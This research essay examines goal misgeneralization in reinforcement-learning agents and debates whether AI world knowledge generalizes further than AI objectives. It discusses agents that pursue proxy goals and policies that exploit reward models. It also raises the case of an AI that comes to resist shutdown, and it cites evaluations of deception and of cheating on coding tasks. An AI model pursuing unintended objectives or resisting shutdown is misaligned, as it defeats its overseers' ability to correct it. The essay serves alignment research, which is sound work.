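Researchers call the behavioural version of this problem goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an agent receiving low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that this can happen even when all the training feedback was correct. In its example, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner. When a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order replaced the expert, the agent kept following and collected more and more negative reward.

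To make the definition precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. The "agent" explanation averages over possible reward functions $R$, weighted by their prior probability $\eta(R)$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\, \eta(R)$$

The "device" explanation likewise averages over fixed rules that turn observations into actions. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and the agent explanation fits its trajectories better on average than the device explanation does.

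They checked this on paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location were given a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while paths that wandered randomly away from the familiar route were given 0.07. But they constructed these paths themselves, so the check doesn't show how well the method works on trained networks. They also say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how low a "low" reward must be.

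A simpler definition shows why the comparison with devices is useful. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão et al., 2023) requires only that some other reward function $R'$ explains the agent's behaviour in both training and test. Without a restriction on $R'$, any behaviour meets this definition. $R'$ can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, so even an agent that gets stuck in a corner would count as pursuing a goal competently.

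Evidence suggests that much simpler descriptions often fit. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then trained some of them on a second shape. They offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and used some of those pairs to fit one score per object for that agent. In 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although the agents had never had to choose between two rewarding objects during training.

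Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the new goal lacked. A correct reward for the new task therefore did not erase the old preferences. But the scores summarize choices, so they don't show whether an agent contains anything that works like a reward predictor.

### The moved coin

The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Across the 100,000 generated levels used in training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

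An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it quite often, so the success rate alone is weak evidence of what the agent aims at. In a replication by Armstrong and colleagues, the trained agent collected the coin in 59.1 percent of levels, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent's behaviour after missing the coin is clearer evidence. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind the agent.

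Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the project, reported this result, and one commenter read the graph as a drop in failures to about a third. The reward function was the same in every level. Those randomized levels only gave the agent experience in which running right and getting the coin had different results.

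Armstrong and colleagues came close to repairing only the reward. They used a proprietary algorithm called ACE to produce two candidate reward functions from images of 50 levels with moved coins, without using any rewards. One candidate corresponded to reaching the coin and the other to reaching the end of the level. A person could pick the right one by comparing two pictures. After training on the new levels with that function as its reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7 percent of levels, compared with 65.4 percent for an agent trained on the average of both candidates.

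This suggests that the original agent failed more because it had the wrong standard of success than because it couldn't reach the coin. But the new agent also had 100,000 steps of practice with moved coins. Training another agent on the wrong candidate for the same number of steps would show how much of the gain came from practice.

### An actor and a critic with different proxies

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, which is model-free, so the agents had no separate transition model. The actor and critic shared most of one network, but in CoinRun they learned different substitutes for the coin.

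The researchers first gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell once the agent had passed it. If the actor had followed the critic's values, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

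The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value the wall. They could differ because, as jbkjr and Langosco explain, the agent doesn't use the value estimate to choose its actions. Correcting the critic after training therefore wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, as in DreamerV3, but in TD-MPC2 or MuZero it could change the behaviour at once. So whether a wrong value estimate acts as an objective depends on how the agent uses it.

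The critic's error is also hard to classify. In training, a wall always had a coin beside it, so "10 points soon" was an accurate prediction near the wall. In the new levels, the same estimate could be a false expectation of the usual reward, or it could mean that the wall itself counts as success. The coin had no effect on the estimate, which shows that the critic relied on other cues, but this is consistent with both readings. The fixed-reward test can't be applied because the agent has no reward predictor $\hat r$ to hold fixed.

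The game Keys and Chests raises the same difficulty. The agent earns rewards only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. The researchers describe this as a learned objective of collecting keys.

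The excess key collecting could equally come from an outdated value estimate. A key was worth nearly a whole chest in training, but a surplus key is worth nothing in the new levels, so an agent with the right reward and old value estimates would also collect too many. If that agent could plan far enough ahead, it would find that the extra keys open nothing and leave them alone, whereas an agent for which keys had become the reward would keep collecting them. Langosco and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between the two because their agent has no planner to extend.

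### Capabilities and dynamics

Langosco and colleagues remark that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the environment's dynamics and its reward function. This intuition is helpful for a planner with separate parts, but their experiments didn't measure knowledge of dynamics. They observed that the agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level. A policy can do that by reacting to what is on the screen, such as by jumping whenever a saw is close, without predicting where it will land.

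The shift was also uneven, because the researchers moved the coin but kept the physics and the kinds of obstacle. This deliberately broke the link between the coin and the end of the level, while the agents used their skills in roughly the same conditions as in training. The design is good for showing that an agent can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal, but it doesn't fairly compare knowledge of dynamics with knowledge of reward, which would need a similar shift in both.

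An agent's capabilities also include more than its transition model. Tamassia and Böhmer's planner had the correct map and perfect knowledge of the dynamics, but it still failed until they changed its search. By the behavioural definition, this would be a capability failure.

### When training favours the intended goal

In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of levels was enough to improve the agent's goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues examined when such levels are too rare to have this effect in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that perfectly pursues a proxy goal could lose a substantial amount of the true reward there.

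Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 of the average return. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well stop at this agent. In general, let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\varepsilon$ the shortfall that training tolerates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if

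$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

then some policy counts as good enough in training and still pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. The theorem establishes that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

The proposed alternative is to minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's return in a level and the best return possible there. An adversary picks the levels where this gap is largest. If the agent ignores the cheese in a maze, the adversary picks mazes where doing so loses a lot of return, even if they are rare in the original data. If the agent can see the whole level, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

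They tested this with PPO agents on three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent.

| Task | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training found the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2 percent share that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In Cheese in the Corner, the regret-based methods all worked at 1 percent, where ordinary training failed. The strongest method, which also edited levels to create similar ones and used the best possible return for each level, worked at every share above zero in all three tasks.

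Without that knowledge, the same method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. It had to use the agent's best result so far as its estimate of the best possible return, and this was often too low in levels with few chests. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the methods could help only if their edits created some. They also need a correct reward in those levels. If the reward predictor wrongly predicts reward at the wall, a search for high regret would measure regret against the wrong best possible return.

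### Recovering a transition model from behaviour

Some agents without a separate transition model may still have one implicitly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that can pursue many goals on request. They offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which it pursues. For example, one goal might be that an action leads to state $s'$ in at most $k$ of $n$ attempts, and the other that it does so more often. The value of $k$ at which the agent changes its choice indicates the probability of that transition.

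The estimate is more accurate for agents that succeed more often and can handle longer sequences of goals. If the agent's chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance, for goals with up to $n$ steps in sequence, then

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. For a transition with probability 0.5 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.24 at $n = 11$ and 0.07 at $n = 101$. For agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover anything about the transition probabilities from the policy.

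In a test of a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

This test requires both a policy and the goal that the policy pursues, so it can't be used on the CoinRun agent, which accepts no goals as input. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a goal from a policy and a known transition model. Behaviour alone reveals only the policy, which isn't enough to separate an unknown goal from unknown beliefs.

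The method could also give wrong results for an agent that accepts goals but misgeneralizes them. Suppose we ask the agent to get the coin and it goes to the wall. If we assume it is trying to get the coin, we may conclude that it expects to reach the coin by going to the wall. Richens and colleagues' basic result avoids this problem by assuming that the agent achieves the goals it is given, but that assumption is most doubtful after a distribution shift. The proof also requires the agent to observe the full state, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the recovered model to plan.

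Looking inside the network can supply some of the missing information. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-free network that plays Sokoban and has 59 channels that store the planned paths of the boxes and the agent. Erasing the contents of these channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. The connections between the path channels represent how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a transition model.

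The path channels also resemble a value estimate, since good and bad signals spread along them and the network chooses the strongest path. But they don't reflect the training reward exactly, because the reward drops by 0.1 points with every step while the signals don't weaken on longer paths. The network usually takes short paths anyway, because its planning process extends each path a few squares at a time and short ones connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

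Part of what looks like the agent's objective is in its search procedure. Someone who read only the value-like signals would conclude that path length isn't part of the network's objective, but its ordinary behaviour suggests that it is. An objective inferred from one part of an agent can differ from the one the whole agent appears to pursue.

### A missing test on model-based agents

No published study appears to test for goal misgeneralization in a Dreamer- or MuZero-type agent. The closest discussion is in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns planners that set their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. A planner that overestimates its chances may choose a bad target. This looks like a wrong goal, but the error is in the planner's estimate of its own abilities. The paper therefore counts fewer such errors as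 an improvement in both capabilities and goals.

CoinRun would be a good place to start. One could train a model-based agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then move the coin and examine what each part of the agent predicts as it approaches the wall where the coin used to be.

| Prediction at the bare wall | Kind of error | Repair to test |
|---|---|---|
| A coin will appear and bring 10 points | Consequences, in the transition model | Correct transitions |
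| No coin will appear, but touching the wall brings 10 points | What counts as success, in the reward predictor | Correct rewards |
| No coin and no points, but a high value just before the wall | Consequences, in the value estimate | Correct values, or a plan that continues past the wall |

All three agents might run to the wall in the same way, but only the second would clearly have a wrong objective. If an agent's predictions were all correct and it still ran to the wall, the fault would lie in its policy or planner.

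DreamerV3's decoder would let researchers see whether the agent's model predicts a coin at the wall, but they would have to retrain the actor after each repair. Repairs are easier to test in MuZero, but its model is only value-equivalent, so it need not reproduce what the agent would observe. It could predict 10 points at the wall without there being any fact about whether it predicts a coin there, and the first two rows of the table would then describe the same agent.

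## The argument that world knowledge generalizes further than objectives

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem*, both from 2022, make the best-known case for expecting an AI's knowledge to hold up better than its objectives. Both men were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. They expect that an AI will one day master fields far from its training, such as biotechnology, but that the training that made it behave well will not carry over.

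Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reality corrects false beliefs wherever an agent goes, because false beliefs lead to wrong predictions.
2. Nothing corrects a wrong objective in the same way. If an objective leads to good behaviour in every training situation, training leaves it alone, even if it would lead to bad behaviour elsewhere.
3. Many different objectives fit the same training behaviour.
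4. Competence therefore extends to new domains, while the intended objective need not.

Suppose the CoinRun agent could keep learning in levels with a new kind of trap. It would soon learn that the trap is deadly, whatever its goal was. But if it had come to value reaching the wall for its own sake, finding no coin there would not change that goal.

Soares adds that training on many different tasks pushes an AI towards the same principles of accurate reasoning. Nothing similar pushes it towards the intended objective, because an AI can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal. Competence may even undermine restraints that worked in training. For example, an AI trained to accept being shut down might later work out that a shutdown would interfere with its other goals.

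Flaws in training also affect competence and objectives differently. Suppose a bug in a training game gives points for walking through a certain wall. An agent that exploits the bug gets better at exploring and planning, which will help it elsewhere, but it learns to seek something its designers never intended. Human feedback has similar flaws. Yudkowsky points out that raters make systematic errors, so an AI that predicts their ratings perfectly has learned the errors too.

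After training, an agent still has a reason to correct its false beliefs, since they make its objective harder to achieve. It has no such reason to correct the objective itself, because it would judge any change by the objective it already has.

Both writers use human evolution as their main example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people did not come to value having many descendants above all else, and they invented contraception. One reader of Soares's post objected that humans have still reproduced far more successfully than other apes. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, also finds evolution a poor analogy for AI training. He prefers to imagine a designer who gives humans innate drives, such as a taste for sugar, and returns 100,000 years later to find ice cream and video games. The designer's position is closer to that of an engineer who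 writes a reward function, but a thought experiment can't show how likely such surprises are.

### The case that objectives generalize further

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues for the opposite order. When developers train a language model on human preferences, the reward model that scores its answers is often a small network attached to a much larger one. Millidge takes this as a sign that judging outcomes is easier than acting well. Language models also learn about human values from the same text as everything else, and people write about values constantly.

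On this view, an objective is a fairly simple function of the world model, so it should improve as the world model does. Suppose a gardening robot values healthy plants and wrongly believes that cacti need a lot of water. After it sees a few cacti rot, its world model predicts that watering will damage them, so it stops watering them, although nobody has corrected its objective. A robot that valued watering for its own sake would keep watering the cacti even after learning that this damages them.

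Millidge also argues that judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. When judging outcomes, an AI can also be cautious and treat any it is unsure about as bad. This caution is much less useful for choosing actions, because an agent that has to achieve something must handle uncertainty more precisely.

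The Go programs show a limit to this argument. Judging a finished game is trivial, but KataGo estimated a 99 percent chance of winning unfinished games it had already lost. Judging a situation is easy only if most of its important consequences are already visible. Millidge also acknowledges that a policy trained directly against a reward model may find the model's errors, as happened with the frozen reward predictors on Atari.

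The two sides are partly comparing different things. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI's beliefs with the objective it acts on, while Millidge compares the ability to judge outcomes with the ability to bring them about. Both sides could be right if a reward predictor generalized better than the policy but worse than the transition model.

They also disagree about what counts as evidence. An AI may know what people value and still act on something else, so Soares says in advance that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence of how hard alignment is. This is consistent with the argument but makes it harder to test. Soares concedes that sceptics may get little new evidence before it is too late.

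Byrnes attributes much of the disagreement to how closely people supervise the AI. He describes a cycle in which an AI produces ideas, keeps those that hold up and builds on them. Each round gives the AI new options, which changes the situations it faces. Experiments and logic can test whether an idea is true, but there is no comparable test for whether it is good.

If people take part in every round, they can judge each new option. Someone who doesn't know how to make a more dangerous virus can still object to making one. An AI that goes through many rounds alone needs an objective that covers options nobody has judged. Byrnes expects AIs to become more autonomous and is mostly pessimistic.

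A reader replied that language models receive far more detailed information about human values than evolution gave people, and that developers can fix problems between one model and the next. Byrnes answered that experience with closely supervised models can't settle what will happen once AIs learn on their own.

### Correcting each part after deployment

For a model-based agent, the first two premises become a claim about training data. When the agent acts in new conditions, it collects triples $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which are enough to retrain the transition model. To retrain the reward predictor, it needs triples $(s_t, a_t, r_t)$, which also require a source of rewards.

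Rewards given by a person are not always available, unlike the score in a video game. They stop when the person leaves, even though the task is still the same, as *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out. The transition model doesn't have this problem because it can be trained without rewards. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), agents train a world model before they receive any task or reward function.

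The value estimate depends on information about both the world and the objective. Suppose the corridors change so that the robot at the junction reaches its charging dock one time in five instead of half the time. It can learn this by observation and lower the junction's value from 0.45 to 0.18. But if its owner no longer wants it to use that dock, observing the corridors won't correct the value.

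The asymmetry also depends on the agent's design. MuZero's transition model doesn't learn from observed next states, so without rewards it too would lose most of its training signal from the environment.

This claim is about which part recovers after a shift, not which part fails first. A transition model could be the first to fail and also the first to recover.

One reader of Soares's post had already divided the problem by component, and expected plans to generalize best because an AI can test them in its world model in any situation. The reader considered the reward function a serious problem because human preferences are complex and the feedback contains systematic errors. They expected the world model to be easier to get right because observations can show that it is wrong, but thought a model that is wrong in only a few places could still do great harm. The evidence on planning is less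 encouraging, since planners with perfect dynamics still failed in nearly a quarter of the episodes on one block-moving task.

### An experiment to test the asymmetry

A direct test would change the dynamics and the rewarded outcomes at the same time, with each change initially reducing the agent's return by about the same amount. The agent would then keep learning from observations without seeing rewards. At intervals, the researchers would replace either its predicted transitions or its predicted rewards with the correct ones and let it plan again. They would still record the true rewards to measure its return.

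The following invented figures show the pattern that the argument predicts.

| Steps of learning after the shift | Return without repair | With correct transitions | With correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 62 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 52 | 62 | 74 |
| 100,000 | 61 | 63 | 88 |

The gain from correct transitions shrinks from 22 points to 2, because the agent has learned the new dynamics. The gain from correct rewards grows from 20 points to 27, because a better transition model lets the agent pursue a correct objective more effectively. If this gain shrank too, that would support Millidge's view that objectives improve along with the world model. A second agent that did receive rewards would show whether the reward predictor could have learned the new outcomes.

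No published study appears to have run this experiment, but several have tested parts of it.

### Learning new dynamics without rewards

The closest study is *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez, 2026). The researchers trained DreamerV3 agents on three tasks with simulated space robots, then locked a rover's front wheel, disabled three of a spacecraft's twelve thrusters, and bent a screwdriver on a robot arm by 15 degrees. The agents had 60 minutes of experience to adapt to the damage. During adaptation, the researchers kept the encoder, decoder and reward predictor frozen, updated the transition model from observations, and retrained the actor and critic in imagination.

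Without adaptation, the agents failed on all three tasks. Agents that adapted without rewards quickly recovered part of their performance, but it later fluctuated and declined, especially on the spacecraft and screwdriver tasks. Agents that received true rewards stayed ahead of them and nearly matched agents retrained from scratch.

The damage did not change the robots' task, so the reward predictor had still been trained on the right one. Orsula and colleagues suspect that updating the transition model gradually changed the latent states until the frozen reward predictor could no longer predict reward from them accurately. If so, learning the new dynamics made the reward predictions worse, which is the opposite of what Millidge expects. But they did not measure the reward predictor's errors, and they did only three adaptation runs per task, all in simulation.

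*Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (Lanier, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that avoided the decline. It freezes the whole world model and trains a small network to correct the model's predictions of the next latent state, so the old reward predictor keeps receiving the kind of latent states it was trained on. On four simulated tasks with changes such as wind or reversed controls, the agents reached high returns and kept them through 3 million updates.

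This contrast fits Orsula and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it. Performance also declined when Lanier and colleagues retrained the transition model in the ordinary way, even with the encoding of each observation held fixed. Overfitting to a small dataset is therefore another possible cause. Versions that retrained every part and received rewards declined even sooner, so reward labels alone don't prevent the decline.

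The method also worked on a small real robot that had to follow a lane with its controls reversed. After learning from about 17 minutes of recorded driving, the agent using this method was the only one of the four tested that could complete laps. However, some of the recordings came from people who drove well, and the simulated tasks used data from an expert policy. Random actions only occasionally provided enough information. The agents received no rewards, but people or policies that already knew the task had chosen which parts of the world the agents learned about.

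A world model can adapt from even less experience. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that pushes a box to a target. A hidden weight that shifted the box's centre of mass reduced success from 86.7 percent to zero, and a cloth under half of the track reduced it to 3.3 percent. After the model learned from observations in three episodes, or 24 images per camera, success rose to 90 and 100 percent respectively. The planner used a goal image, so the test involved no reward predictor.

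### Guessing rewards the agent cannot see

These robot studies kept the objective fixed and changed the dynamics. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested the reward predictor instead. Their agent waters plants in a small grid world, earning a point for watering a dry plant and losing one for watering a wet one. It sees these rewards only in the left half of the room and learns to predict them in the right half.

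When both sides had the same kind of plant, the agent did almost equally well on each. The researchers then added cacti on the right. Watering a cactus reduced the agent's score by one point, but the agent never observed this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though they looked different. It encountered cacti throughout training, but nothing it observed corrected the error.

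This is direct evidence that a wrong reward prediction can persist while an agent keeps learning. But the agent had no transition model, so the experiment can't show whether its knowledge of the dynamics would have done better. The agent also couldn't work out the penalty from what happened to the plants, unlike the robot that watched its cacti rot.

Caution helped with other unfamiliar plants. In another experiment, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward predictors and optimized the policy for the most pessimistic of ten drawn at random. The agent then watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about a fifth as often, and familiar plants slightly more often. This supports Millidge's point about treating uncertain outcomes as bad, as long as doing nothing is safe. A cautious agent may let an unfamiliar plant die if it needs water.

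An agent can also infer missing rewards from its own past behaviour. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) trained agents with rewards in a few environments, then without them in many others. Their method treated successful behaviour from the rewarded environments as demonstrations and inferred a reward from it. This worked better than a reward predictor trained directly on the observed rewards.

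Finn and colleagues also found that such a predictor often worked better than reusing the old policy, because the reward depends less on the rest of the environment. This supports Millidge's comparison between judging and doing. But their approach assumes that the old behaviour reveals the intended objective. If the CoinRun agent used its own successful runs as demonstrations, it could infer that the goal was to reach the wall.

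### Where beliefs go uncorrected

An agent can correct a false belief only if it does something that exposes the error, and MuZero's predictions were worst for actions it rarely took. Some errors are also fatal the first time, so the agent cannot learn from them.

Smaller prediction errors don't guarantee better decisions. Suliga and colleagues gave two versions of their model three episodes of practice each in simulation, one with an ordinary box and the other with a weighted box. On the weighted box, the ordinary-box version achieved about 95 percent of the weighted-box version's reduction in prediction error for one camera and 72 percent for the other camera. But it succeeded in only 6 percent of attempts, compared with 72 percent for the weighted-box version.

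Experience can correct an agent's beliefs about the conditions it meets without making its knowledge more general. The version trained on the weighted box succeeded with an ordinary box only 54 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the original model. KataGo similarly learned to defend against particular rings and then lost to new ones.

Most of the component experiments tested agents that had stopped learning, so they bear on only part of the argument. When a frozen transition model fails at pulling out a peg, for example, this counts against the idea that competence extends to new situations immediately, but the agent might still be able to learn the task from experience. Soares expects future AIs to do well in new fields without special training, and failures by small agents can't refute a prediction about much more capable systems.

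### Whether value failures count

Many failures attributed to value estimates, including KataGo's, were wrong predictions about consequences, which observed outcomes can correct. They are therefore not evidence that objectives generalize worse than world knowledge.

These failures are better understood as limits on competence. In the three-by-three mazes, knowledge of the next step carried over to new layouts, but values learned from the same data did not. An AI that can predict the next step but not its long-term consequences may fail through lack of competence before a wrong objective affects what it does.

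However, an agent needs real or predicted rewards to correct its value estimates. KataGo can correct its estimates because the rules score every finished game. An agent that has no reward predictor and receives no rewards after deployment can correct neither a false expectation of reward nor a wrong objective, so the two may have the same effect.

Findings from adversarial attacks and offline training apply only partly to other settings. An adversary finds rare errors that an agent might otherwise never meet. The edge-of-reach collapse depends on the agent never acting in the real environment, so it is little evidence about the value estimates of an agent that keeps learning with rewards. But an agent that no longer receives rewards is much like an offline learner with respect to its reward predictor, because it has a fixed set of labels and a policy that keeps optimizing against them.

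### What can correct an objective

The premise that nothing corrects a wrong objective is too strong if people keep giving feedback. In Atari games, new comparisons kept agents from exploiting the reward predictor for long, which fits Byrnes's emphasis on supervision. But feedback doesn't always remove an old objective, since some maze agents kept preferences from an earlier task after further training with correct rewards for a new one.

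CoinRun strongly supports the premise that many objectives fit the same training behaviour. But many transition models can also fit the same training data, especially if they only have to be value-equivalent or are learned only from an expert's actions. The difference may be that later observations can rule out wrong transition models, while ruling out wrong objectives usually takes feedback about the objective itself.

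### From small agents to language models

Knowledge and objectives are harder to separate in a language model. It usually has no distinct transition model, and once deployed it normally runs without the reward model that scored its answers in training. A language model can also correct some beliefs without changing its weights, for example by reading an error message and revising its code.

The agent in the plant experiment had no information about cacti except what it could see in the grid. A language model has probably been trained on text saying that too much water kills cacti, and it may also have information about what its users would want. A small agent can therefore predict reward wrongly because it lacks information that a language model has. To show that a language model has a wrong objective, researchers would need cases in which it correctly identifies what its users want and then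 deliberately does something else.

Researchers could also try to change a model's behaviour without changing its relevant knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, comes close to this. Two models received identical data for 95 percent of their reinforcement learning. For the other 5 percent, one continued with standard tasks, while the other was rewarded for showing traits such as honesty and caution in conversations about health.

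The second model did better on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. Conversations about health probably taught it little about programming, so the improvement more likely came from a change in its behavioural tendencies than from new knowledge. This is evidence that good behaviour can extend well beyond the domain where a model learned it.

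Jagadeesh and colleagues did not measure how far the model's knowledge generalized under the same change of domain, so their results can't show which of the two generalizes further. Their tests also covered situations in which people, or graders designed by people, could still recognize good behaviour, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are most concerned about situations in which neither can.
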